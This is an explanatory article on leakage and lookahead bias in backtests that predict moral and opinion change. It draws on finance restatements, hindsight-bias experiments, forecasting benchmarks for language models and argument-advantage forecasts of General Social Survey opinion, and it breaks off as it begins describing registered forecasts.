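# Lookahead bias and leakage in backtests of moral change prediction

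## What it means to backtest a prediction of moral change

A backtest gives a forecasting method only the information available at some past date, called the as-of date, has it predict what came next, and scores the predictions against what has happened since. Investors have long tested trading rules this way. Social scientists, philosophers and AI researchers now use backtests to check whether a theory, a list of criteria or a language model would have predicted later shifts in what people consider right or wrong. Leakage is any route by which information from after the as-of date reaches the prediction, and lookahead bias is the resulting inflation of the score.

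A backtest could check whether a method given only texts from before 1800 would have predicted the abolition of slavery. Writers of the time disagreed about whether slavery would end. Adam Smith, lecturing in Glasgow in the 1760s, said that it "has hardly any possibility of being abolished" (Garrett, 2025, *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets*). Smith thought slavery deeply unjust and usually more expensive than free labour, but he argued that slaves made up most of the planters' wealth, that planters would never submit to losing it, and that people in general love to dominate others. In a 1791 sermon, *The injustice and impolicy of the slave-trade*, the Connecticut theologian Jonathan Edwards argued against slavery from the golden rule and from the harm it did to industry, population and military strength. He also predicted that vigilant effort would end slavery within fifty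 years, according to the Library of Congress's *A 1791 Anti-Slavery Sermon*.

A method that predicts abolition agrees with Edwards rather than Smith, but its builder already knew that slavery would be abolished. Even if the builder is scrupulous, one correct yes-or-no answer proves little, because a coin flip would be right half the time. Edwards's fifty years ran out in 1841. By then Britain had freed the slaves in most of its colonies, but the United States did so only in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. The prediction in his sermon can therefore count as right or wrong depending on the country and deadline in the question, and anyone who writes the question today knows these dates. A correct answer would count for more if it named a place and a date, gave a probability, and were one of many predictions, including some about changes that never happened.

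### Value change, moral progress and the reasons for testing

Value change is a shift in what a population holds to be right or wrong, whether or not the shift is an improvement. In the General Social Survey (GSS), a repeated survey of American opinion running since 1972, the share of respondents who call same-sex relations "not wrong at all" rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, according to figures in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026). A fall would also be a value change, and the same paper cites research that found support for LGBTQ+ rights declining after years of increase. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines moral progress, by contrast, as societal improvement in moral beliefs and practices, with the abolition of slavery as an example.

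A survey can show that support for a view rose from 11% to 62%, but the tester has to judge whether that change was an improvement. Because the tester's own moral views are partly a product of the changes being tested, what counts as a correct answer in a backtest of moral progress depends on present-day values. Backtesting predictions of value change requires only a record of what people came to think, though even that is hard to get.

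Social scientists have the most straightforward reason to run backtests, which is to test their theories of why opinions change. Almost any such theory can explain a history that its author already knows. It is harder to use the theory to predict, from the surveys of 1990, which opinions would change by 2020. Some work uses past surveys for a different purpose. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained language models on 3,110 opinions from 68,846 GSS respondents, partly to estimate what Americans thought in years when nobody had asked them.

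Philosophers argue from historical trends such as the "expanding circle", the idea, familiar from Peter Singer's work, that moral concern has widened from kin to tribe to nation to humanity. If the trend is real and continues, it is some evidence about which present practices later generations will condemn. But a pattern that is obvious in retrospect may not have been visible earlier, and a backtest is one way to check whether it was. Ghenis also describes a proposed field, axiological futurism, that would study future values systematically and look for the best predictors of value change.

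Developers commonly train language models on the approval of present-day people, and Qiu and colleagues fear that widely used models will then entrench present moral mistakes. Ghenis proposes addressing this problem partly by forecasting where values are heading. With a related aim, *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) uses language models to forecast how the values of demographic groups shift from one wave of the World Values Survey, an international survey series, to the next. Even a perfect forecast of opinion in 2060 would leave open whether people in 2060 will be right.

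### The parts of a backtest

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the task of forecasting an event as

*p* = P(*Z* = 1 | *I*ₜ), with *t* < *τ*.

Here *Z* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, *t* is the as-of date, *τ* is the date on which the answer becomes known, and *I*ₜ is everything available before *t*. The forecast *p* is admissible only if it depends on nothing outside *I*ₜ. A live forecast meets this condition automatically because nobody has the later information, but in a backtest the tester has to enforce it at every step.

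| Part | In the slavery example | How later information can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will Britain end slavery in its colonies by 1850? | The tester picks the topic, place and deadline knowing the outcome |
| Evidence | Books, pamphlets, laws and trade figures from before 1800 | Some texts carry wrong dates or later edits; a search tool ranks old texts by their later fame |
| Forecaster | A theory, a checklist, a panel of raters or a language model | The theorist has read the history, and the model's training text contains it |
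| Outcome record | The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 | Several records exist and the tester takes the one that fits |
| Score | Squared error of the stated probability | The tester settles on a measure after seeing the results |
| Baseline | "Slavery goes on as in 1800" | The tester picks a rival forecast that history has already refuted |

Xu and colleagues name two of these routes. In feature leakage, the evidence contains information from after the as-of date. In parametric leakage, the outcome was in the language model's training data, so the leak is present in every test, even when the evidence is clean. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's training data may include text from after its stated training cutoff. They add that the question itself can leak, because the fact that it can already be graded sometimes reveals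 the answer. They prefer to test forecasters on questions that are still open and wait for the outcomes. Researchers run backtests because that wait can last months or years, or even decades for moral opinion.

The outcome record has to come from after the as-of date, so the concern is whether it measures the right thing at the right time. Often no such record exists. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) put contested moral questions to language models whose knowledge stops at an earlier period, then looked for opinion polls to compare with the answers. No survey from the 1930s covered the topics, so the paper used the oldest available poll instead. The answers and the polls agreed in direction on five of eight items. The paper treats this as evidence about the model's historical voice and does not claim to have tested it against opinion from the model's era.

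### Point-in-time data

Finance researchers encountered this problem early. To test whether a rule for picking shares would have made money in the 1970s, a researcher needs company accounts from the 1970s, and usually takes them from a database that has been updated since. Banz and Breen (1986), in *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, compared portfolios built from the standard database, COMPUSTAT, with portfolios built from one free of lookahead and selection bias. The returns differed significantly, and the two databases led to different conclusions about the same hypothesis.

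Point-in-time data remedy this by preserving, for each past date, the figures that the public could see on that date. According to *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals* (Breitschwerdt, 2015), such data show when a figure became known and what it was at that time. An ordinary database instead dates each figure to the end of the financial year and overwrites it whenever the company issues a correction.

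Siemens, for instance, closed its 2012 financial year on September 30. On November 8 it announced operating income of €7,044 million. The audited report of November 28 gave €6,929 million, and a year later the company restated the figure as €6,372 million. If a researcher in 2014 runs a backtest with an as-of date of October 31, 2012, an ordinary database supplies €6,372 million, although no trader had any figure on that day. Many researchers delay all figures by two or three months to allow for publication, but they still get the restated figure.

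Such corrections are routine. Breitschwerdt found that 78% of more than 5,500 companies in developed markets had restated their audited annual revenue within 400 days. Breitschwerdt's employer sells point-in-time data and has an interest in the finding, but the comparisons are specific enough to be informative. For the thousand largest European companies, a strategy based on earnings yield (profit relative to share price) had a cumulative return of 335% with point-in-time data, against 252% for one based on cash flow. With ordinary data and a three-month delay, the cash-flow strategy returned more, 315% against 275%.

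The American energy company Enron is the standard example of a large restatement. Its *Form 8-K* (2001), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 8 of that year, corrected the company's net income for four past years.

| Year | Net income as first reported ($ million) | Net income as restated ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 9 |
| 1998 | 703 | 590 |
| 1999 | 893 | 643 |
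| 2000 | 979 | 847 |

Suppose an investor backtests, as of mid-2000, a rule of buying any company whose net income grew by more than 20% in the last financial year. The figures traders had at the time showed Enron's income growing by 27%, from $703 million to $893 million, so an investor following the rule would have bought Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001. The restated figures show growth of only 9%, from $590 million to $643 million. If the restated figures have overwritten the originals in the database, the backtest will wrongly show that the rule avoided Enron, even though nobody cheated and the restated figures are more accurate.

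The same two questions apply to historical texts. Smith's remark that slavery could hardly be abolished survives in a student's notes from 1762–63, which were discovered in 1958 and first published in 1978. A text collection that files the notes under 1763 makes the Siemens mistake of dating an item by its origin instead of its release. The passage is inadmissible in a test of what a well-read person could have foreseen in 1800, but it may be admissible in a test of whether the ideas of the period contained the answer. The tester has to decide beforehand which of these to test. Release dates also matter for surveys. The 2022 GSS came out in May 2023, so a forecaster with an as-of date of December 2022 should not have it.

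Forty years after Banz and Breen, finance researchers still apply these precautions unevenly. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested AI trading systems. Only 50 reported splitting their data consistently by time, and 48 reported a control for survivorship bias, the distortion from leaving out companies that failed.

### Scores and the naive baseline

For a forecast that states a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

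Brier = (*p* − *Z*)².

A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster in 1800 gives an 80% chance that slavery in Britain's colonies will end by 1850. It did end, so the outcome is 1 and the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecaster who shares Smith's pessimism and gives 5% scores (0.05 − 1)² ≈ 0.90. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. With several questions, the tester averages the scores.

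The Brier score is a proper score, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead worsens it to 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

Many moral backtests predict a percentage in a survey, and for these the common measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between forecast and result:

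MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ|,

where *y*ᵢ is the actual value, *ŷ*ᵢ the forecast and *n* the number of forecasts. If a method forecasts 40% and 60% for two years in which the survey found 42% and 57%, its errors are 2 and 3 points and its MAE is 2.5 points.

An error of that size means little without something to compare it with. The naive baseline predicts that the last observed value will not change. In the earlier example of the question on same-sex relations, with 2000 as the as-of date, that value is 29%. Later surveys found 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021, so the baseline is off by 13, 28 and 33 points and has an MAE of 24.7.

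Beating the naive baseline here takes no insight into morality. A straight line through the values for 1990 (13%) and 2000 (29%), extended past 2000, gives an MAE of about 1.5 points. A line through 1973 (11%) and 2000 gives 13.8. The data up to 2000 don't show which starting year is right, and a tester who has seen the later surveys will find good reasons for starting in 1990. The naive baseline would have been nearly unbeatable for an opinion that did not change, so the margin over it also depends on which opinions are in the test.

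### What a moral backtest lacks

A financial researcher who suspects leakage can usually turn to more data. Breitschwerdt's figures on reporting and restatement come from about 225,000 quarterly observations. Ghenis tested only 16 survey questions, from a survey that had completed 35 waves by 2024. Changes on the scale of abolition have no survey waves to test against, and the available cases are a handful of countries that influenced one another.

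Leakage also takes longer to discover in moral prediction than in trading. A trading rule that succeeded in a backtest only because of leakage is likely to perform poorly within months of its first real use. But a flawed method for predicting the moral opinions of 2060 can go uncorrected for most of its author's career, and during that time the backtest is the main evidence for it.

Measures of moral change are more open to dispute than stock prices, because the proportion of Americans who find something "not wrong at all" depends partly on how they are asked. The GSS relied on face-to-face interviews until 2020, mixed several methods in 2021 and has since worked mainly over the web, where people may answer sensitive questions more candidly. Ghenis notes that this switch may explain some of the movement between 2021 and 2024, but does not correct for it because the survey's organisers have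 not published an estimate of the effect. Researchers also disagree about which questions belong in the test. Ghenis's questions include whether people are generally fair and whether the government spends too little on education. The World Values Survey items in *Beyond Static Snapshots* range from political interest to religious values, and ethical norms are one of ten themes.

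## Hindsight in the choice and wording of questions

Anyone who writes questions about abolition today knows the outcome. Psychologists have found that people who know an outcome think it was easier to foresee than it was, an effect they call hindsight bias.

### Hindsight bias

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read only the description, while four others were also told that a particular outcome had happened. Each of these four groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four reports were false. Students without a report gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, and those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%.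 The false report of a Gurkha victory raised the average probability of that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. Across all the events, the reported outcome received a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The reports also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of one sentence in the description, about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses, on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. A tester who searches texts from 1800 for the forces that led to abolition may overrate some of them in the same way.

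In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the gain was 8.7 points. Someone trying to write the questions a person in 1800 would have asked faces much the same task.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran a very close replication with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; an exploratory analysis put the effect at 0.12. The database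 also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its summary is so similar to that of the 2025 study that both may describe the same data.

The wider literature supports a moderate effect. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and called the effect small, but their correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews nearly agree. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events than for trivia questions, and for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones, so the bias may be weaker than average in moral history. However, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025),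 Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it.

### Questions that give away their answers

A question can leak its answer even if its wording is neutral. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage and illustrate it with a question that someone could have asked in 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" Suppose a tester in 2025 collects old questions whose answers are known and includes this one. The queen would have turned 100 in April 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died. A forecaster who knows that the test dates from 2025 can therefore answer "no" without considering her age or health.

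The same reasoning works for any question. Let *p* be an honest forecast on the as-of date. Let *a* be the probability that the tester would already know the answer if it were "yes", and *b* the same probability if it were "no". Given that the question is in the test, the probability of "yes" is

P(yes | in the test) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

For the queen in 2025, *a* is 0, so the result is 0 whatever *p* was. If *a* and *b* are equal, the result is *p* and nothing leaks. They have been equal for this question since April 2026, because by then a tester would have known the answer either way.

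Predictions of moral and legal reform usually leak in the other direction. The question "Will this country legalise same-sex marriage by 2050?" can be answered "yes" as soon as the country does so, but nobody can confirm a "no" before 2050. A test that keeps only the questions with known answers therefore favours methods that predict more reform. Suppose that in 2000 a method gives each of 20 countries a 50% chance of legalising same-sex marriage by 2050, and that exactly ten will do so. If six have done so by 2026, the test consists of six questions, all with the answer "yes". The method's Brier score is 0.25, and it seems to have badly underestimated change. A rival method that gives every country 95% scores 0.0025, which is nearly perfect, although it would score 0.45 on all 20 questions.

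This distortion can arise even when the forecaster does not exploit it. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event. The forecaster's probabilities still appeared too low, because the events that had already happened were disproportionately early ones. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 had a deadline after the day of data collection, and all 35 events had necessarily occurred. Including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

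Paleka and colleagues looked for logical leakage in published benchmarks for language models. In a 2024 benchmark by Halawi and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In a 2025 benchmark by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster who knew when the test took place. Paleka and colleagues do not show that these flaws changed any published conclusion. A few per cent may matter little in a test with thousands of questions, but in a moral backtest with 16 questions, one leaking question is 6% of the test.

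### Questions written after the fact

Testers who need more questions often write them after the events, from news reports. Newspapers report what happened far more often than what did not, so the answers tend to be "yes". The questions also contain details that nobody could have thought to ask about. One question in a set by Dai and colleagues was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that set are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgement subjective.

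They also measured how well the wording alone predicts the answers. They took a small language model from 2021, which could not have known the events, and trained it on earlier questions from the same set without giving it any documents. On later yes-or-no questions, where a constant answer would have been right half the time, it was right over 80% of the time. On questions with four options, it was right up to 80% of the time, against 25% by chance. The same procedure scored 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, another forecasting site where users write the questions before the outcome is known. A high score on news-based questions can therefore come from recognising a style of question rather than from foresight.

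Careful instructions to the question writer do not solve the problem. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had one language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another select the best. The prompts told the models not to give away the answer, but over 40% of the selected questions still did. The researchers had the second model rewrite the revealing passages and then discarded any question that still contained the answer word for word. After all their filters, 7% of the original 745,000 questions remained.

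If almost every question in a moral backtest has the answer "yes, opinion changed", the tester probably chose the questions by looking at what had changed. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions before the outcomes existed. Only 29.1% turned out "yes", close to the rate of about 30% on Metaculus. These questions covered a few months of politics and business, so they do not show how often moral campaigns succeed within decades.

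### What a moral question reveals

Asking a forecaster in 1800 about slavery reveals that slavery is worth asking about. Suppose that people in 1800 disputed 50 practices, of which five had become unacceptable by 1900. A present-day tester includes all five because they are famous, and adds five of the other 45 for balance. A forecaster with no knowledge of the issues should give each of the 50 practices a 10% chance of becoming unacceptable. The right figure for the ten practices in the test is 50%, because the tester chose them with hindsight.

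*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) shows the difference between knowing which topics will matter and knowing what will happen. Mao used several methods to generate astronomy questions as of the end of 2020 and compared them with later papers. Later research took up 96% of the questions that came directly from a language model and 73% of those from random templates, but it answered only 15% of the model's questions and 11% of the random ones. Mao's explanation is that the model had memorized which subjects became important but had no specific foresight. A person who writes moral questions for a backtest today also knows which subjects became important.

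An open question can avoid naming the issue, for example by asking which legal practices of 1800 most people in Britain would condemn in 1900. The forecaster then has to think of slavery unprompted. But someone has to decide whether an answer such as "the cruelty of masters" counts, and people can disagree widely about this. In Mao's study, two human raters judged whether later papers had answered a question or only addressed it in part, among other options. Their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

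A question can also use categories that did not exist at the as-of date. The word "homosexual" first appeared in print in 1869. English law in 1800 punished an act, sodomy, with death. A tester could ask whether England would legalise homosexuality by 1900, and the answer would be "no", since legalisation began in 1967. In the terms of the period, the question might be whether sodomy would still be a capital crime in 1900. The answer is also "no", but this time because Parliament ended the death penalty for sodomy in 1861. A method that predicted greater leniency would fail on the modern wording and pass on the older one. Neither wording is wrong, but a tester who knows the history can choose between them.

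Deadlines give the tester a similar choice. In the earlier example of colonial slavery, a forecast of 80% easily beat one of 5% because the deadline was 1850. With a deadline of 1830, three years before the Slavery Abolition Act, the same forecasts score 0.64 and 0.0025, so the 5% forecast wins. Both dates are round numbers, so neither would seem to have been picked to favor a forecast. A tester can remove this freedom by giving every question the same deadlines, say 25, 50 and 100 years after the as-of date.

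### Appiah's three signs

Hindsight can also enter when someone derives criteria from known cases and then tests them on the same cases. *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (2010), a *Washington Post* essay by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, proposes criteria that invite this mistake. Appiah names three signs that later generations will condemn a practice: people have already heard the arguments against it; its defenders mostly appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral counterarguments; and its supporters practise "strategic ignorance" by avoiding facts that might force them to face the harm.

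Appiah illustrates all three signs with slavery. The case against it had been around for centuries, its defenders asked how they could grow cotton without slaves, and people who ate sugar did not think about how it was produced. Because he uses slavery to illustrate the signs, its fit with them is not evidence for them. Even for slavery, the fit depends on the date. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina defended slavery as "a positive good", which is a moral counterargument. Someone applying the signs that year could have concluded that slavery lacked the second sign, 28 years before the United States abolished it.

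A fairer test uses other cases, including causes that failed. Appiah mentions Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a movement that now seems misguided. The table applies the signs to the United States in 1900, for one cause that won and one that failed.

| Sign | Excluding women from the vote | Selling alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| People have heard the arguments | Yes: the Seneca Falls convention demanded the vote in 1848 | Yes: the physician Benjamin Rush attacked strong drink in 1784 |
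| Defenders avoid moral arguments | Partly: many appealed to women's nature, but others argued that the vote would harm families | Partly: many appealed to custom and tax revenue, but others to personal liberty |
| Supporters avoid the facts | Unclear: the exclusion was open, and nobody had to look away | Yes: temperance novels described the ruined families that drinkers preferred not to think about |
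| What happened | Women won the vote nationwide in 1920 | A national ban began in 1920 and ended in 1933 |

On this scoring, the signs point more clearly to the condemnation of alcohol than to votes for women. Another scorer could reverse the result, for example by arguing that male voters ignored the conditions of working women. Whoever fills in the table knows which cause won, and Fischhoff's students show that knowing an outcome can change which facts seem relevant. The result also depends on the deadline, since a test that ended in 1925 would have counted Prohibition as a success.

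In Appiah's defence, he offered the signs as a guide and did not claim to have tested them. He asks whether there is a way to "guess", calls his own examples "contenders", and warns that people at the time can find it hard to tell a movement like abolition from one like Prohibition. A guide to which practices deserve a second look can be useful even if it raises many false alarms. If the defenders of a practice have no moral argument for it, that is also a reason to reconsider it, whatever later generations think.

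Still, Appiah writes that the signs mark a practice as "destined for future condemnation", and some readers took this literally. Vegan.com's *Washington Post: Future Generations Will Condemn Us for Tolerating Factory Farming* describes the signs as a "three-point system" for identifying what will "ultimately be outlawed". The essay's four candidates are American prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of the elderly and the treatment of the environment. In the part of the essay that The Capital Times (2010) reprinted, Appiah goes through the signs for prisons with the words "Check, check and check". None of the four predictions has a deadline, so events could confirm them but never refute them.

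### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to take the questions from records of the period. A tester could draw 200 petitions at random from those that reached the House of Commons in 1800 and turn each demand into a question with fixed deadlines. The sample would include abolition only if a petition about it happened to be drawn, and it would also include many grievances that are now largely forgotten. Parliamentary debates could also supply questions, as could opinion surveys for more recent dates.

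The closest precedent is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which tested how well language models predict the results of economics experiments. Two models wrote and checked the questions using only the plans researchers had filed in advance. They did not see the resulting papers or the scoring method. Of the 14,103 questions they produced from 39 studies, only 5,307 could be matched to a result in the papers, and 1,459 remained after further checks. At that rate of roughly 10%, the 200 petitions would yield about 20 usable questions.

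The losses are unlikely to be random. A demand that later generations took up left laws, polls and histories that a tester can check the answer against, while a forgotten one may have left nothing. Dropping every question without a clear later record therefore selects questions by hindsight. The tester could instead count a demand as unmet unless there is evidence that it succeeded, and accept some errors. Period documents also leave out whatever people could not or dared not raise. An enslaved person in Jamaica, for example, had little chance of petitioning Parliament. Survey questions are easier to grade because their wording stays the same, but a tester can use only those that the organisers kept asking.

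To prevent logical leakage, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which a tester could by now have verified every possible answer. In the formula above, this makes *a* and *b* both equal to 1. The number of questions lost depends on the time horizon. Lehmann would have had to discard only 35 of 2,018 questions, but a test of long-term moral predictions made in 2000 would lose every question with a deadline of 2050. Lehmann suggests saving some of them by asking for a probability for each year instead of one total. If a forecaster in 2000 gave separate probabilities for reform by 2010, 2020, 2030 and so on, a tester can now score the first two. This works only if the forecaster gave the separate figures at the time or the method can generate them.

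Finally, testers can have the questions written by people who do not know the method. A writer who does not know that the method relies on Appiah's signs cannot favour issues where those signs are easy to find. Vivalt applied the same principle to grading by not showing the forecasts to the reviewers who matched questions with published results. Mao adds that testers should freeze the questions before anyone consults the later evidence, or the wording will drift towards what the tester has since learned. In Mao's system, anyone who edits a published question has to issue a new version of the test.

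Using separate question writers takes time and staff, and a writer who knows nothing about the method may produce many questions that it cannot address. It also does not remove the writer's own hindsight. Freezing a question prevents later changes, but if a question about abolition was written in 2026, the outcome had already shaped it. Astronomers can write questions about discoveries still to come, but anyone writing questions about 1800 today knows how the nineteenth century ended. For distant as-of dates, separate writers are therefore useful mainly for turning a random sample of period documents into questions, and they should have as little say as possible in which issues the test includes.

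## Present-day annotators as a source of evidence about the past

Even if a tester takes every question from period documents, the evidence can still leak the outcome. Suppose a theory holds that an opinion gains support when fairness considerations favour it. To backtest the theory from 1980, the tester needs to know how fair each opinion seemed in 1980. Usually nobody asked at the time, so the tester uses present-day annotators, who are living people or current AI models whose ratings serve as evidence about an earlier period.

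Later events can affect such ratings. Annotators may know the winning side's arguments better because they have heard them more often. They also know things that people at the time did not. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so respondents in 1970 had one more reason than respondents today to associate it with harm. People also sometimes choose arguments to suit an opinion they already hold. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people often used arguments about harm strategically when debating women's bodily autonomy. If opinions change first and the arguments follow, ratings collected afterwards will make it look as if the arguments changed the opinions.

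### How much correlation leakage can create

A simple model illustrates the size of the problem. For each opinion *i*, let

*R*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ + *λC*ᵢ,

where *R*ᵢ is the rating that present-day annotators give, *T*ᵢ is the rating that people at the as-of date would have given, *C*ᵢ is the later change in support, and *λ* is the strength of the leak. If *λ* is 0, present-day ratings are as good as period ratings.

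Now suppose that the true ratings have no relation to later change, so the theory is worthless. Write σ_T for the standard deviation of the true ratings and σ_C for that of the changes. The covariance of *R* and *C* is then *λ*σ_C², and the standard deviation of *R* is √(σ_T² + *λ*²σ_C²). The correlation is therefore

corr(*R*, *C*) = *k* / √(1 + *k*²), with *k* = *λ*σ_C / σ_T.

If the leaked part has half the standard deviation of the true ratings, *k* is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.5/√1.25 ≈ 0.45. This correlation comes entirely from the annotators' knowledge of what happened, yet it is large enough that many social scientists would be pleased with it. With *k* = 0.25 the correlation is 0.24, and with *k* = 1 it is 0.71.

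Leakage can also make a weak theory look strong. If the true ratings correlate with later change at *ρ*, the observed correlation is (*ρ* + *k*) / √(1 + 2*ρk* + *k*²). With *ρ* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.5, this gives 0.70. Recruiting more annotators averages out their individual quirks but doesn't remove the leakage, because they all share it.

### Argument advantage

The clearest real case is moral argument theory, which Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues in Sweden have developed since 2015. According to the theory, arguments from harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments from authority, loyalty and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. An opinion has an argument advantage if arguments from harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion. The theory predicts that opinions with an argument advantage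 will spread, and that those with a larger advantage will spread faster.

Suppose that liberals and conservatives are both evenly split on an issue and that everyone occasionally hears an argument from the other side. For every ten liberals who switch to the advantaged opinion, perhaps six switch away from it. Among conservatives, who respond to both kinds of argument, ten switch each way. At first only liberal opinion moves. But as more liberals hold the advantaged opinion, conservatives hear it defended more often, so their opinion shifts in the same direction, though more slowly.

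To measure argument advantage, researchers ask participants a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Participants then see a list of general arguments, for example that someone acts unfairly. They tick the ones that justify their own answer, and then the ones they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) gives an example with four kinds of argument: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If a participant ticks harm and fairness for "yes" and only liberty for "no", the score for "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The argument advantage of an answer is its average score across all participants, which lies between −1 and 1.

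### From ratings to forecasts

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, turned these scores into forecasts for the General Social Survey. Let *y* be the share of people who hold an opinion, and let logit(*y*) = ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)). The forecast for *τ* years after a starting year *T* is

logit(*y*_{T+τ}) = logit(*y*_T) + (*α* + *β* · AA)*τ*,

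where AA is the argument advantage. The logit scale keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%. The numbers *α* and *β* are the same for all opinions.

For each starting year, the researchers estimated how fast each opinion had been moving, using only surveys up to that year. They then fitted a straight line relating these speeds to argument advantage across all the opinions. For 2010, this gave *α* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.23, and the values for later starting years were almost identical.

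This fitting respects the as-of date, but the ratings do not. They come from surveys published in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021), eleven years after the earliest starting year. A forecaster in 2010 would have had neither these ratings nor the theory.

In 2010, 42% of respondents to the GSS question on same-sex relations answered "not wrong at all". If this opinion has an argument advantage of 0.27, its yearly drift is 0.01 + 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.072, or 0.577 over the eight years to 2018. The logit of 42% is −0.323. Adding 0.577 gives 0.254, which converts back to 56%. Here *τ* counts calendar years, since the study's target date is *T* + *τ* = 2018. The GSS normally takes place every two years, so mistaking *τ* for the number of surveys would give four instead of eight and lower the forecast to 49%.

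The survey found 57% in 2018. If people in 2010 would have produced a score of 0.17 instead of 0.27, a forecast without the leak would have been 52%. Inflating the ratings by 0.10 would therefore reduce the error from five points to one. The example illustrates what a leak could do, but it is not evidence for the theory because its argument advantage is an assumed figure.

### The backtest on 63 issues

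Strimling and colleagues used the method to forecast 2018 opinion on 63 moral issues from four starting years. They compared it with a baseline of no change and with a forecast that extends each opinion's past trend. The table gives the mean squared error of each method, in squared percentage points.

| Starting year | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
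| 2012 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| 2014 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2016 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

Taking square roots for the 2010 forecasts gives typical errors of 4.5 points for argument advantage, 5.3 for trends and 6.7 for no change. The comparison with trends matters most because a trend forecast already assumes that opinions keep moving in the same direction, so argument advantage has to be more accurate than trends to show that the arguments improve the forecast.

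Argument advantage predicts change clearly better than trends do over eight years, but no better over two. The researchers attribute this to sampling error, which is large compared with the small changes that happen in two years. Leakage would produce the same pattern, and the backtest can't rule out either explanation. A rating from around 2020 can reflect eight years of change after the forecast begins if the starting year is 2010, but only two if it is 2016.

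### The registered forecasts

The same study includes a test that mostly or entirely avoids this problem. Before the next GSS wave was released, the researchers registered forecasts for 102 opinions, along with the scoring method. They had already measured the argument advantage of 75 of these opinions and collected new ratings for the other 27. The forecasts would count as successful if their squared error was smaller than that of the no-change forecast.

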